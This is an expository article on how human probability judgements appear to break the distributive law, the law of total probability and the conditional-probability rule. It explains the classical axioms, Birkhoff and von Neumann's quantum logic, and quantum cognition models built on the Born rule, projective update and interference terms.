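# Violations of distributivity and of the conditional-probability rule in human judgement, and the quantum-logic account

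## The classical rules of probability

Classical probability theory assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to uncertain events and sets rules for combining those numbers. Statisticians rely on it, economists use it to describe rational decision-makers, and many psychologists use it to model thought. People's judgements often depart from it. They rate two events together as more probable than one of the two alone. Fewer of them accept an offer when they do not know the outcome of an earlier event than when they know it, whatever that outcome was. Their answer to a survey question can change if a different question comes before it.

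The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began collecting such findings in the 1970s, and many explanations since then have appealed to mental shortcuts. In the 1990s a smaller group of researchers instead borrowed the mathematics of quantum theory, an approach now called quantum cognition. In that mathematics the distributive law, a basic law of classical logic, can fail. Whether the evidence justifies such a large departure from classical logic depends in part on what the classical rules require, which is less than many accounts of these experiments suggest.

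### Events as sets

Kolmogorov gave probability theory its standard form in a German monograph of 1933, published in English as *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950). He starts with all the possible outcomes and treats each event as a set of outcomes. His example is two tosses of a coin, which have four possible outcomes: HH, HT, TH and TT. The event "the same side comes up twice" is the set containing HH and TT.

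When events are sets of outcomes, "and", "or" and "not" are operations on sets. "A and B" contains the outcomes that lie in both A and B, "A or B" contains those that lie in at least one of them, and "not A" contains every outcome on the list that is not in A. Two events exclude each other if they share no outcome. Events with these operations form a Boolean algebra, named after the nineteenth-century logician George Boole. Two of its laws matter for the experiments.

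The commutative law makes "A and B" the same event as "B and A", but it concerns only the order in which A and B are stated, not the order in which they happen. "Heads on the first toss and tails on the second" is the same event as "tails on the second and heads on the first", since both describe HT. "Tails on the first and heads on the second" describes TH, a different event that may have a different probability. Dzhafarov and Kon (2017), in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*, insist on this distinction because psychologists have often written as though events that differ only in temporal order had to be the same event in classical probability.

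The distributive law makes "A and (B or C)" the same event as "(A and B) or (A and C)". For sets the proof takes one line: an outcome that lies in A, and also in B or C, must lie in A and B or else in A and C, and the same reasoning runs backwards. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2022), in *Nondistributivity of human logic and violation of response replicability effect*, work mainly with the simplest case, where C is "not B". Since every outcome lies either in B or outside it, the law then reads:

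A = (A and B) or (A and not B)

With the coins, let A be "heads first" and B "heads second". Then "A and B" is HH, "A and not B" is HT, and together they make up A. The equation A = (A and B) or (A and not B) can fail in quantum logic, where propositions are subspaces of a vector space rather than sets.

### The axioms and the law of total probability

In Kolmogorov's axioms for a finite list of outcomes, the whole list is an event, and if A and B are events, so are "A and B", "A or B" and "not A". Every event has a probability of zero or more, and the whole list has probability 1. If A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. This last axiom, additivity, is the most substantive; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes non-negativity and the total of 1 as largely matters of convention. The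 axioms do not determine the probability that a coin lands heads, which has to come from knowledge of the coin.

The law of total probability follows in two steps. Distributivity splits A into "A and B" and "A and not B", as above. These two parts exclude each other, because no outcome lies both inside and outside B, so additivity lets one sum them:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

If someone's judgements violate the law of total probability, the violation alone does not show which premise failed. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (Blutner and beim Graben, 2014) separates the law's premises and discusses a rival theory that keeps events as ordinary sets but replaces probabilities with capacities, which are weights that need not be additive. Suppose an urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportion. A cautious person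 might give weight 2/3 to "not red" but weight 0 to both "green" and "blue", since either colour might be missing. The weights of "green" and "blue" then sum to 0 rather than 2/3, so the law of total probability fails even though the distributive law still holds for every set of balls in the urn.

Busemeyer and Trueblood argue in *Theoretical and empirical reasons for considering the application of quantum probability theory* that a quantum model need not obey the law of total probability, because quantum logic does not always obey the distributive law. That is correct, but a person whose estimates violate the law of total probability does not necessarily have a non-distributive logic. The person may instead have non-additive weights, or may simply have given careless numbers.

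### Conditional probability and Bayes' theorem

The probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that also belongs to A:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero

For a fair die, the probability of a 1 given an odd number is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. Kolmogorov defines conditional probability as this quotient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this technical usage may not match what people ordinarily mean by "given". In experiments, "the probability of A given B" can mean an estimate made on the supposition of B, a belief held after learning of B, or the share of people who choose A after an experimenter has announced B, and the definition does not automatically apply to any of these.

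Multiplying both sides by P(B) gives P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B). Putting this and its counterpart for "not B" into the law of total probability yields the form that most experiments use:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

The weights P(B) and P(not B) sum to 1, so P(A) is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities and must lie between them. This bound is useful to experimenters because it holds for any value of P(B), which they often cannot measure. Testing it assumes the conditional-probability rule as well as distributivity and additivity.

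Bayes' theorem comes from writing the same conjunction in two ways. By the commutative law, "A and B" is "B and A", so P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A). Dividing by P(A) gives:

P(B given A) = P(A given B) × P(B) / P(A)

Here B is usually a hypothesis and A is the evidence. The theorem relates probabilities that a person holds at one time. A further norm is that someone who learns A should then adopt P(B given A) as their new degree of belief in B. Philosophers defend this norm with arguments about sure betting losses (Dutch-book arguments).

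### A worked example

Imagine that 100 office workers answer two questions: first whether they live in the city (B), then whether they cycle to work (A).

| | Lives in the city (B) | Lives elsewhere (not B) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles to work (A) | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Does not cycle (not A) | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

For a worker picked at random, P(A) is 0.40, the sum of 0.30 and 0.10. Half of the city dwellers cycle, so P(A given B) is 30/60, or 0.50, and P(A given not B) is 10/40, or 0.25. Their weighted average, 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40, is also 0.40. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a cyclist lives in the city as 0.50 × 0.60 / 0.40, or 0.75, which matches the 30 city dwellers among the 40 cyclists.

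No set of answers from these 100 people could break the rules, because each person is counted in one cell and the cells of a row add up to the row's total. But suppose a researcher asks another 100 workers only the cycling question, and 55 say yes. No weighted average of 50 and 25 per cent can reach 55. The rules still hold within each group, but the second group may differ from the first by chance, or the question about residence may have changed how the first group understood the question about cycling.

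### What counts as a violation

Kolmogorov's account of how to apply his theory starts with a set of conditions that can be repeated any number of times, and events and their probabilities are defined relative to those conditions. Dzhafarov and Kon build their case on the same idea. Two answers have a joint distribution, a single table like the one above, only if something pairs them, as when the same person gives both. Answers from different groups, or to the same questions in a different order, are not paired in this way, so the axioms do not constrain how their frequencies compare. In a reply to a commentary by Khrennikov, Dzhafarov and Kon (2018) apply this to the two-slit experiment in physics, which inspired much of the talk of violations. The rate at which particles reach a detector with both slits open differs from the sum of the rates with one slit open at a time. They argue that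 the expectation that the rates would add across these arrangements was an assumption about physics, and that it has been shown to be false.

States of knowledge work the same way. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, imagine a population in which half the people would repeat a bet only if they knew they had won the first round, and the other half only if they knew they had lost it. Half the population bets again after news of a win, half after news of a loss, and nobody without news. The rate of zero falls outside the supposed bounds, although each person's preferences are consistent. News of a win is an intervention that replaces one probability distribution with another, whereas conditioning on a win stays within a single distribution.

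Researchers on the quantum side concede much of this. *Quantum-like Description of Probabilistic Data from Shafir-Tversky Experiments* (2007) traces the failures to probabilities that belong to different contexts and finds them unsurprising. Jerome Busemeyer, a leading figure in the programme, told Dzhafarov and Kon in 2018 that by "violation" he and his colleagues mean that an event's probability can depend on which other events an experimenter records with it. Busemeyer and Trueblood still object that Kolmogorov recognised that different experiments need different lists of outcomes, but his theory has no coherent principle for relating them. Dzhafarov and Kon do not consider this a defect, since in their view an abstract mathematical theory makes no empirical predictions, and quantum models are special-purpose theories that make some.

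Both sides can therefore agree that a comparison across conditions tests the axioms together with an assumption that links the conditions. This assumption is usually a classical Bayesian model, in which one joint distribution covers every condition and answering a question doesn't change the underlying state of mind. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, find that order effects and similar results rule out models of this type but not classical state-changing models, which use ordinary probabilities while letting an answer change the underlying state.

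### Three kinds of data

The linking assumptions a test needs depend on what the experimenter records, and one person's numerical estimates need the fewest. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student with a concern for social justice. Blutner and beim Graben report average ratings of 0.38 for "Linda is a bank teller" and 0.51 for "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so no single distribution can assign both probabilities. If the same people gave both ratings, at least one person broke the rule, provided that the ratings express degrees of belief and the participants understood the statements as the experimenter did.

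Averages need more care with the conditional-probability rule because it contains a division, so averaged judgements can break the rule even when each person's judgements follow it. Suppose two people both put P(A and B) at 0.2, but one puts P(B) at 0.2 and the other puts it at 0.8. Their conditional probabilities, P(A given B), are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.625. Dividing the average of P(A and B) by the average of P(B) gives 0.4.

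Choice frequencies across groups are shares of people and need not match any participant's beliefs. Tversky and the psychologist Eldar Shafir asked students whether they would buy a non-refundable holiday in Hawaii. The share who would buy was 54 per cent if they knew they had passed an exam, 57 per cent if they knew they had failed, and 32 per cent if they did not yet know. The study tested the sure-thing principle, a rule about one person's preferences, but later authors read the percentages as a violation of the law of total probability. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, examine a similar experiment with a two-player game and make explicit the assumption that links the percentages to the law. If B stands for what a player expects, the usual calculation treats every uninformed player as certain of one outcome or the other, which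 excludes mixed expectations. If B stands for what the opponent actually did, an uninformed player cannot respond to it, and the law holds trivially.

Frequencies of successive answers come from people who answer two or more questions in turn. Pothos and Busemeyer (2022), in *Quantum Cognition*, cite a Gallup poll in which 50 per cent of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57 per cent did when asked about Al Gore first. For each question order, pairing the answers by respondent gives a joint table that obeys all the classical rules. The dispute concerns only the comparison between the two tables. Dzhafarov and Kon show that a difference between the tables proves little by itself, using the question "Is this the first question I am asking?", whose correct answer changes with its position. The Clinton result is more interesting because nothing in the wording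 refers to position, so the difference needs a psychological explanation.

According to the quantum account, one set of principles from quantum theory describes all three kinds of data more naturally than classical Bayesian models do. These principles use subspaces in place of sets and allow an answer to change the state of mind. The account does not require quantum physics in the brain. Pothos and Busemeyer (2013), in *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, say they are agnostic about that, and Tull and Ozawa allow that the quantum description may emerge from an underlying classical system such as a neural network.

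## How quantum logic gives up the distributive law

The distributive law holds for sets because every outcome lies either in B or outside it. In *The Logic of Quantum Mechanics* (1936), the mathematicians Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic for quantum physics in which a state can lie outside both B and "not B".

In classical mechanics, the state of a system is a point whose coordinates give the positions and momenta of its parts. A proposition that an experiment can test corresponds to a set of these points, so the propositions form a Boolean algebra. In quantum mechanics, the state is a vector in a Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) and can be pictured as an arrow from the origin. A proposition corresponds to a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. The subspace for A contains the states in which a test of A is certain to give yes. If it lies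 inside the subspace for C, then A implies C, because any state that makes A certain also makes C certain.

| | Events as sets | Propositions as subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | The outcomes in both | The intersection |
| A or B | The outcomes in at least one | The span, the smallest subspace that contains both |
| not A | All other outcomes | The orthogonal complement, all vectors at right angles to A |
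| Always true | The whole list | The whole space |
| Never true | The empty set | The zero subspace, which contains only the origin |

The intersection of two subspaces is always a subspace, so "and" works much as it does for sets. The union usually is not, because adding a vector on one line to a vector on another gives a vector on neither. Birkhoff and von Neumann therefore use the span for "or". Bacciagaluppi (2013), in *Is logic empirical?*, explains the span as the most stringent test that a system is certain to pass whenever it is certain to pass the test for A or the test for B. Negation also changes, because "not B" holds only in states that are certain to answer no to the test for B, rather than in every state that is not certain to answer yes.

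### Three lines in a plane

Let B be the horizontal axis of a plane, so that "not B" is the vertical axis, and let A be the diagonal at 45 degrees. The two axes span the plane, since every vector in it is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical one. Hence:

A and (B or not B) = A and (the whole plane) = A

The diagonal meets each axis only at the origin. "A and B" is therefore the zero subspace, "A and not B" is too, and so is their span:

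(A and B) or (A and not B) = 0 or 0 = 0

One side of the distributive law is a line and the other is a proposition that is never true. Birkhoff and von Neumann give a physical example. Let B be the proposition that a particle is on one side of a plane in space, and let A be the proposition that its wave is symmetric about that plane. A particle in the symmetric state is certain to be on one side or the other, but it is not certain to be on either particular side.

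Quantum logic gives up only half of the distributive law. "(A and B) or (A and not B)" still implies A, because both of its parts lie inside A, but A no longer always implies "(A and B) or (A and not B)".

"A and B" is the zero subspace at any nonzero angle between the lines A and B, even one degree. At zero degrees, it is the whole of A. The lattice of subspaces (the system of subspaces with these operations) represents whether two lines coincide or are at right angles, but not how close they are to either.

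### The weaker law that survives

Quantum logic keeps a restricted form of distributivity, the orthomodular law:

If A implies C, then C = A or (C and not A)

For example, let C be a plane in three-dimensional space and A a line in it. The line in C at right angles to A is "C and not A", and the two lines together span C. So a proposition still splits into a stronger proposition and a remainder.

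Birkhoff and von Neumann preferred a more demanding rule, the modular law, which requires "A or (B and C)" to equal "(A or B) and C" whenever A implies C. Substituting "not A" for B gives the orthomodular law. They valued the modular law partly for its link with probability. It holds in any lattice whose propositions have a suitable "dimension", where the dimensions of A and B have the same total as those of "A and B" and "A or B", as the probabilities of sets do. Subspaces of a finite-dimensional space meet this condition, but the modular law can fail in infinitely many dimensions. *The birth of quantum logic* (Rédei, 2007) uses von Neumann's letters to reconstruct why the two men rejected the infinite-dimensional lattice and postulated an abstract projective geometry instead. Later quantum logicians mostly settled for the orthomodular law. According to *A Bridge Between Q-Worlds* (2018),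 it is the strongest analogue of distributivity that projections on a Hilbert space generally satisfy.

### Distributivity and commuting projections

Each subspace has a projection, which maps a vector to the nearest point of the subspace. P and Q are the projections onto A and B. PQ means "apply Q, then P", and P and Q commute if PQ = QP. The central theorem, which Ozawa and Khrennikov trace to a remark by Birkhoff and von Neumann, is that A = (A and B) or (A and not B) holds exactly when P and Q commute.

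Suppose the equation holds. Every vector in A is then a sum u + v, with u in "A and B" and v in "A and not B". Applying Q keeps u and removes v, so the result still lies in A, which means that QP = PQP. Each projection equals its own transpose (conjugate transpose in a complex space), and transposing a product reverses its factors, so transposing both sides gives PQ = PQP. Therefore PQ = QP.

For the converse, suppose that P and Q commute, and take any vector x in A. This vector is the sum of Qx, which lies in B, and x − Qx, which lies in "not B". Because x is in A, Px = x, so PQx = QPx = Qx. Qx therefore lies in A, and so does x − Qx. Every vector in A is thus the sum of a vector in "A and B" and a vector in "A and not B", as the equation requires.

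The condition PQ = QP treats A and B alike, so A splits along B exactly when B splits along A. Ozawa, in *Quantum Set Theory Extending the Standard Probabilistic Interpretation of Quantum Theory* (2015), takes the splitting equation as the definition of commuting. With three propositions, one instance of the distributive law can hold even when some of them are incompatible. For example, if A implies B, then "A and (B or C)" and "(A and B) or (A and C)" both equal A, whatever C is. Ozawa and Khrennikov therefore require every instance that can be formed from the three propositions and their negations. All of these hold exactly when each pair of projections commutes.

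Robert Griffiths points out in *The Logic of Consistent Histories* (2011) that quantum logic restricted to a set of commuting projections is ordinary propositional logic. A quantum model therefore departs from the classical rules only where it treats some questions as incompatible.

### "And" does not depend on order

In quantum logic, "A and B" is the same as "B and A" even when A and B are non-commuting, although that word can suggest otherwise. The order in which two subspaces are named changes neither their intersection nor their span. Ozawa and Khrennikov stress this point because authors seldom mention it. Order matters only when one applies projections in turn.

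Sequential and lattice conjunction differ when A is the diagonal and B is the horizontal axis. Projecting the vector (1, 0) onto B leaves it unchanged, and then projecting it onto A gives (½, ½). In the other order, projecting onto A gives (½, ½), and projecting that onto B gives (½, 0). The two results are different and neither is zero, whereas the lattice conjunction is the zero subspace in both orders. A person described by this model could say yes to B and then yes to A, although no state of mind makes both answers certain at once.

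The distinction limits what quantum logic can explain. Birkhoff and von Neumann observe that if one proposition implies another, its probability is never higher than the other's. "A and B" implies A in quantum logic as in classical logic, so the lattice conjunction cannot be more probable than A. Giving up the distributive law therefore does not by itself explain the ratings in the Linda problem. Order effects likewise concern successive answers. They bear on the distributive law only through the theorem, and only if answering a question projects the state of mind.

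### The commutator projection and the state of mind

Each office worker in the earlier example belonged to one of four cells. Quantum logic has counterparts to these cells, but they need not fill the space. The commutator of A and B is the span of all four:

com(A, B) = (A and B) or (A and not B) or (not A and B) or (not A and not B)

If the questions are compatible, the commutator is the whole space. For two oblique lines in a plane, it is the zero subspace, since no state gives certain answers to both questions. Ozawa and Khrennikov use the projection onto the commutator to measure distributivity, and the projection onto its orthogonal complement to measure non-distributivity.

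Intermediate cases need at least three dimensions. In a space with axes x, y and z, let B be the plane through x and z, and let A be the plane through z and the diagonal between x and y. The two planes share the z axis, and the other three cells are zero. The commutator is therefore the z axis, one dimension out of three.

This measure shows where in the space the law fails, but it does not depend on the size of the angle. Lines one degree apart and lines 45 degrees apart both have a commutator of zero. The size of the algebraic difference PQ − QP does vary with the angle. It equals the sine times the cosine, which is about 0.017 at one degree and 0.5 at 45 degrees. Two questions can thus violate the distributive law completely in the lattice while the order of the projections makes almost no difference, and an experimenter could hardly distinguish a person answering them from a classical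 reasoner.

Because the commutator is a subspace, distributivity can also be defined for individual states. Ozawa and Khrennikov say that it holds in a state if the state lies in the commutator. In the three-dimensional example, the distributive law holds for someone whose state points along z, who would certainly answer yes to both questions. It fails for someone whose state points along x, who would certainly say yes to B but has no settled answer to A. The pair of subspaces is the same for both people, and only their current state of mind differs. In a larger space, the commutator can also contain states in which the answers are uncertain but follow the classical rules.

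They make this refinement because psychologists can put people into very few well-defined states, whereas physicists can prepare a particle in many states and so test a law that should hold in all of them. A psychology experiment is therefore likely to support, at most, a claim about one state. A classical result in that state would not show that the two questions are compatible in general. If the state does lie in the commutator, projecting it onto either subspace or its complement keeps it there, so asking the questions cannot move the person's state out of the classical region.

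The commutator projection formally counts as a yes-or-no measurement, but Ozawa and Khrennikov concede that it is hard to specify a procedure for carrying it out. They instead propose an indirect test, in which the experimenter asks one question, then another, then the first again.

### Is it a logic?

Birkhoff and von Neumann made the modest claim that their calculus resembles the usual one for "and", "or" and "not", and they ended by asking what experimental meaning the intersection and span of two propositions could have. For compatible measurements, separate observers can take the readings and combine them, but this method doesn't work for incompatible measurements. Ozawa and Khrennikov partly answer the question by proving that "A and B" is certain in a state exactly when both A and B are certain, and that the two projections then commute in that state.

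Critics of classical logic had mostly doubted its laws of negation, but the 1936 paper uses mechanics to argue that distributivity is "the weakest link in the algebra of logic". Intuitionistic logic, for instance, gives up the law that every proposition is either true or false but keeps the distributive law, so a logic can be non-Boolean and still distributive.

Hellman (1980), in *Quantum logic and meaning*, distinguishes two attitudes to quantum logic. Some, including the physicist Josef Jauch, regard it as a useful algebraic structure that is strictly speaking misnamed "logic", and they leave classical logic unchanged. Others, most forcefully the philosopher Hilary Putnam, regard it as a rival to classical logic. In *Is logic empirical?*, first published in 1968, Putnam argued from the history of geometry. Euclid's axioms had seemed to be necessary truths until general relativity gave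 physicists reason to reject them as a description of space. Putnam held that quantum mechanics could likewise give reason to reject the distributive law, which would make logic "in a certain sense, a natural science".

Putnam's motive was realism about the quantum world. In *How to Think Quantum-Logically* (1974), he considers a particle called Oscar that has some position and some momentum, though for no pair of values is it true that Oscar has this position and that momentum. In classical logic these statements contradict one another, because the distributive law implies that if Oscar has some position and some momentum, it has a particular pair of them. Putnam rejected the distributive law so that he could say a particle has both properties without assigning it a pair of values.

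Bacciagaluppi divides Putnam's position into three claims. Nearly everyone, eventually including Putnam, rejected the claim that quantum logic dissolves the paradoxes of quantum mechanics. Horvat and Toader (2023) explain in *Quantum Logic and Meaning* that one obstacle is a theorem by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker. It shows that in spaces of more than two dimensions, no assignment gives every quantity a definite value while respecting the mathematical relations between the quantities. Bacciagaluppi considers it fairly uncontroversial that quantum mechanics motivates a special logic for a limited class of propositions. Most of the remaining argument concerns Putnam's claim that quantum logic is the true logic, and that the everyday "and", "or" and "not" have always been quantum connectives.

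Arthur Fine objected in 1972 that the law that fails in quantum mechanics differs from the classical law, because the words in it have changed their meaning. Horvat and Toader make this precise. In classical logic, but not in quantum logic, the truth values of B and C determine whether "B or C" is true. Suppose B is the x axis and C the y axis in three dimensions, and a proposition is true only in states that lie in its subspace. A state on the diagonal between the two axes makes B and C false but "B or C" true. If the state tilts towards z, all three are false. "And" keeps its classical truth table, but "or" and "not" lose theirs, and the distributive law contains "or".

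Horvat and Toader's argument assumes that two connectives cannot have the same meaning if only one of them has a truth table. The argument succeeds if "the premises are true" means that each premise is true. It fails if the phrase means that their conjunction is true, because each quantum connective can then have a truth table on some interpretation, though never all three at once. Horvat and Toader accept that their conclusion holds only under the truth-table assumption and the first reading of "the premises are true".

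Even if the quantum connectives are legitimate, they may only supplement the classical ones, as the philosopher Michael Dummett argued and Bacciagaluppi develops further. A state on the diagonal lies on neither axis, so the ordinary statement "it lies on the horizontal axis or on the vertical axis" is false. That statement makes sense even though no subspace corresponds to it. To replace classical logic, Putnam would have had to show why such statements are illegitimate, and physics alone cannot show that.

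Ian Rumfitt argued in 2015 that anyone who proves that distributivity fails must use distributivity in the proof. Iulian Toader replies in *Distribution can be Dropped* (2024) that this confuses two meanings of "distributivity", because the proof uses the classical law while its conclusion is about a different one. This reply removes the circularity, but it also makes quantum logic look much less like a correction of classical logic.

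### Quantum logic as a logic of human reasoning

Putnam's argument was about how physical properties combine, so its failure doesn't settle how people think. People can reason by incorrect rules, so a psychologist may hold that human reasoning violates the distributive law without holding that the law is false. For the same reason, the usefulness of quantum logic in physics isn't evidence for the psychological claim. Ozawa and Khrennikov conjecture that the brain includes a special system that processes information by quantum logic. They link this system to Kahneman's idea of fast, intuitive thinking, but say the link is only an association at present.

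The objection about meaning does carry over to psychology. Suppose a respondent has no settled view on whether Bill Clinton is honest. In a quantum model, the respondent's state lies between the subspaces for "honest" and "not honest", and "honest or not honest" is certain although neither part is. The respondent will probably accept that sentence, but so would a classical reasoner who had no idea about Clinton. Agreement therefore does not show that the respondent's "or" works like a span.

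Saul Kripke argued against Putnam that one cannot adopt a logic as one adopts a scientific hypothesis, because one already needs logic to work out what the hypothesis implies. In *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, Williamson argues instead that people can come to accept a logic much as they accept other theories. He separates scientific logic from folk logic, which he compares to the instinctive "folk physics" people use without education, and observes that a rule of inference corresponds psychologically to a pattern of transitions between beliefs. This suggests that better evidence of non-distributive reasoning would show people believing "A and (B or C)" without being disposed to move to "(A and B) or (A and C)".

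Probability estimates, choices and poll answers do not record such transitions. They can support a model in which two questions are incompatible. If answering a question also projects the state of mind in that model, the theorem implies that the propositions about the respondent form a non-distributive lattice. The respondent might still readily apply the distributive law when drawing an inference.

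## How a quantum model assigns probabilities to answers

The lattice of subspaces determines which answers a state of mind makes certain, but experiments measure how often people give an answer or how probable they judge an event to be. Quantum models of judgement calculate these numbers using two further rules. The Born rule gives the probability of an answer to one question. Projective update gives the state of mind after that answer, and applying the Born rule to this new state gives the probability of the next answer.

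### The Born rule

A quantum model represents a person's state of mind by a vector of length 1, the state vector ψ. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, use each axis of the vector space to represent a combination of features that Linda might have, such as "feminist, young, straight". The coordinate of ψ along an axis, called its amplitude, expresses how strongly someone who has read about Linda believes that the combination describes her. All the axes that include "feminist" together span the subspace for "Linda is a feminist".

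Let Q be the projection onto the subspace for B, and let ‖x‖ stand for the length of a vector x. According to the Born rule, the probability of B is the squared length of the projected state:

P(B) = ‖Qψ‖²

Busemeyer and colleagues compare the probability of an answer to R² in a regression, the share of the variation that the predictors account for. The answer has probability 1 if the state lies inside the answer's subspace and 0 if the state is at right angles to it.

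Squaring the lengths ensures that the probabilities of B and "not B" sum to 1. Qψ and the remainder ψ − Qψ are at right angles, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths sum to the squared length of ψ, which is 1. Pothos and Busemeyer cite a theorem by the mathematician Andrew Gleason, which shows that in three or more dimensions, every additive way of assigning probabilities to subspaces comes from the Born rule, applied either to one state vector or to a weighted mixture of several.

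A superposition is a state vector that lies between the subspaces for two answers. A person in a superposition of "happy" and "unhappy" is in neither state, and answering the question produces an answer that did not exist before. In a mixture, the person is definitely one or the other, but researchers do not know which. Both descriptions can give the same probabilities for a question asked once, so researchers need data on more than one question to tell them apart.

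Psychologists also use the Born rule in two ways. In models of choices or polls, ‖Qψ‖² is the probability that a respondent says yes, while in models of probability estimates it is the number the respondent reports. The second use has no counterpart in physics because, as Busemeyer and colleagues remark, nobody can ask an electron to judge the probability that it is in an excited state. They leave open how a person would arrive at the number.

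### An example with two questions

Tull and Ozawa take an example from a textbook by Busemeyer and Peter Bruza. The horizontal axis of a plane stands for yes to question B and the vertical axis for no. The state vector is (0.8367, 0.5477). Squaring the coordinates gives probabilities of 0.70 for yes and 0.30 for no.

The axes for question A lie at 45 degrees to those for B. Yes to A is the diagonal through (1, 1), and no to A is the diagonal through (1, −1). Projecting the state onto the first diagonal gives (0.692, 0.692), whose squared length is 0.958. Projecting it onto the second gives (0.145, −0.145), whose squared length is 0.042. This person would almost certainly say yes to A if A were asked first.

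So far, a classical model could give the same probabilities, since many ordinary tables, like the one for the office workers, have 0.70 and 0.958 among their totals. The two theories make different predictions only when one person answers both questions. To predict those answers, the quantum model has to specify how the first answer changes the state.

### Projective update

Let P be the projection onto A. Under projective update, a person who answers yes to A moves to the projected state, rescaled to length 1:

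new state = Pψ / ‖Pψ‖

Applying the Born rule to the new state gives the quantum version of conditional probability:

P(B given A) = ‖QPψ‖² / ‖Pψ‖²

Multiplying by P(A), which is ‖Pψ‖², gives the probability of the sequential conjunction:

P(A, then B) = ‖QPψ‖²

Projective update is an assumption that the Born rule does not imply. Other quantum instruments give the same probabilities for a first answer but leave a different state afterwards. Under projective update, a person asked the same question twice in a row always gives the same answer, because the first answer moves the state into the subspace for that answer.

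The assumption needs more interpretation for probability estimates. Busemeyer and colleagues think the state changes when a person concludes that something is true, not when the person states a probability. Someone judging "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller" first supposes that Linda is a feminist, which projects the state, and then judges "bank teller" from the projected state. They suggest that the person probably goes back to the story before the next judgement and resets the state. This is plausible, but an experimenter does not observe the projection or the reset. In a poll, the respondent's first answer at least shows which projection the model should apply.

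In the example, a person who has said yes to A is on the diagonal, halfway between yes and no to B. Either answer to B then has probability ½. The same holds after every other first answer, since all the angles are 45 degrees. This gives a full table for each order:

| Pair of answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | 0.479 | 0.350 |
| A yes, B no | 0.479 | 0.150 |
| A no, B yes | 0.021 | 0.350 |
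| A no, B no | 0.021 | 0.150 |
| Total | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probability of answering yes to A and then no to B is 0.48, but the probability of answering no to B and then yes to A is only 0.15, because the first sequence starts with an almost certain answer and the second with an unlikely one. The total probability that the two answers disagree is 0.50 in either order. This is an instance of the QQ equality, which every projective model satisfies.

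### When the classical rule returns

If P and Q commute, the quantum formula for conditional probability becomes the classical one. As the previous section showed, every vector in A is then the sum of a vector in "A and B" and a vector in "A and not B". Pψ lies in A, so it splits in this way, and applying Q keeps only the part in "A and B". QP is thus the projection onto the intersection, ‖QPψ‖² is the probability of "A and B", and

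P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

The office workers fit such a model. The four cells have probabilities 0.30, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30, and each has its own axis, with an amplitude equal to the square root of its probability. Learning that a worker cycles removes the two axes for non-cyclists. The remaining squared amplitudes are 0.30 for the city and 0.10 for elsewhere. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25, as Bayes' theorem does, since the two calculations differ only in notation.

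Compatible questions need an axis for every combination of answers. Busemeyer and colleagues describe Linda by three yes-or-no features connected with feminism, which make 8 combinations, and by profession and salary level, which make another 8. A single classical table covering both groups needs 64 cells. If the two groups of questions are incompatible, they can share one space of 8 dimensions, with one group's axes rotated relative to the other's. Busemeyer and colleagues argue that this smaller space would suit a person who has seldom thought about the two topics together. The mathematics does not determine which questions are incompatible, so the modeller has to decide in advance. As a rule of thumb, Pothos and Busemeyer suggest asking whether settling one question would be likely to interfere with thinking about the other.

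### The interference term

The law of total probability fails in the example. The probability of yes to B is 0.479 + 0.021 = 0.50 when A is answered first, but 0.70 when A is not asked. The classical bound also fails, because both conditional probabilities are ½, so any weighted average of them is ½.

To find the difference in general, split the state into its A part and its "not A" part:

ψ = Pψ + (ψ − Pψ)

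Apply Q to both parts and call the results u and v. Then Qψ = u + v, and the Born rule gives

P(B) = ‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2u·v

Here u·v is the inner product of the two vectors, which is positive if they point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposed ones. (If the amplitudes are complex numbers, one takes its real part.) The first two terms are the probabilities of "A, then B" and "not A, then B". Hence:

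P(B) = P(A, then B) + P(not A, then B) + interference term

In the example, the A-yes part of the state is (0.692, 0.692) and the A-no part is (0.145, −0.145). Along the B-yes axis, the two parts have the same sign and add up to 0.837. The square of that sum is 0.70, while the separate squares sum to 0.50, so the interference term is +0.20. Along the B-no axis, the parts have opposite signs and partly cancel. Their sum is 0.548, whose square is 0.30, so the interference term is −0.20.

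The two terms have to cancel because the answers to B have a total probability of 1 whether or not A comes first. If the projections commute, both terms are zero, since u then lies in A and v lies in "not A", at right angles to it. The size of an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the term for B lies between plus and minus twice the square root of P(A, then B) × P(not A, then B). In the example this limit is 0.20, and the interference reaches it. With complex amplitudes, a modeller can obtain any value within the limit by adjusting one angle, as models of the face-categorisation task do. This flexibility makes a good fit weaker evidence for the model, but data beyond the limit would count against it.

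Interference always comes with an order effect. Suppose there were no order effect, so that "A, then B" had the same probability as "B, then A", and "not A, then B" had the same probability as "B, then not A". The total probability of B with A asked first would then equal P(B, then A) + P(B, then not A). This sum is P(B), since someone who has said yes to B must then answer yes or no to A, so the interference term would be zero. Tull and Ozawa prove this for a much wider class of models, and also show that two projective questions produce no order effect in any state if and only if their projections commute.

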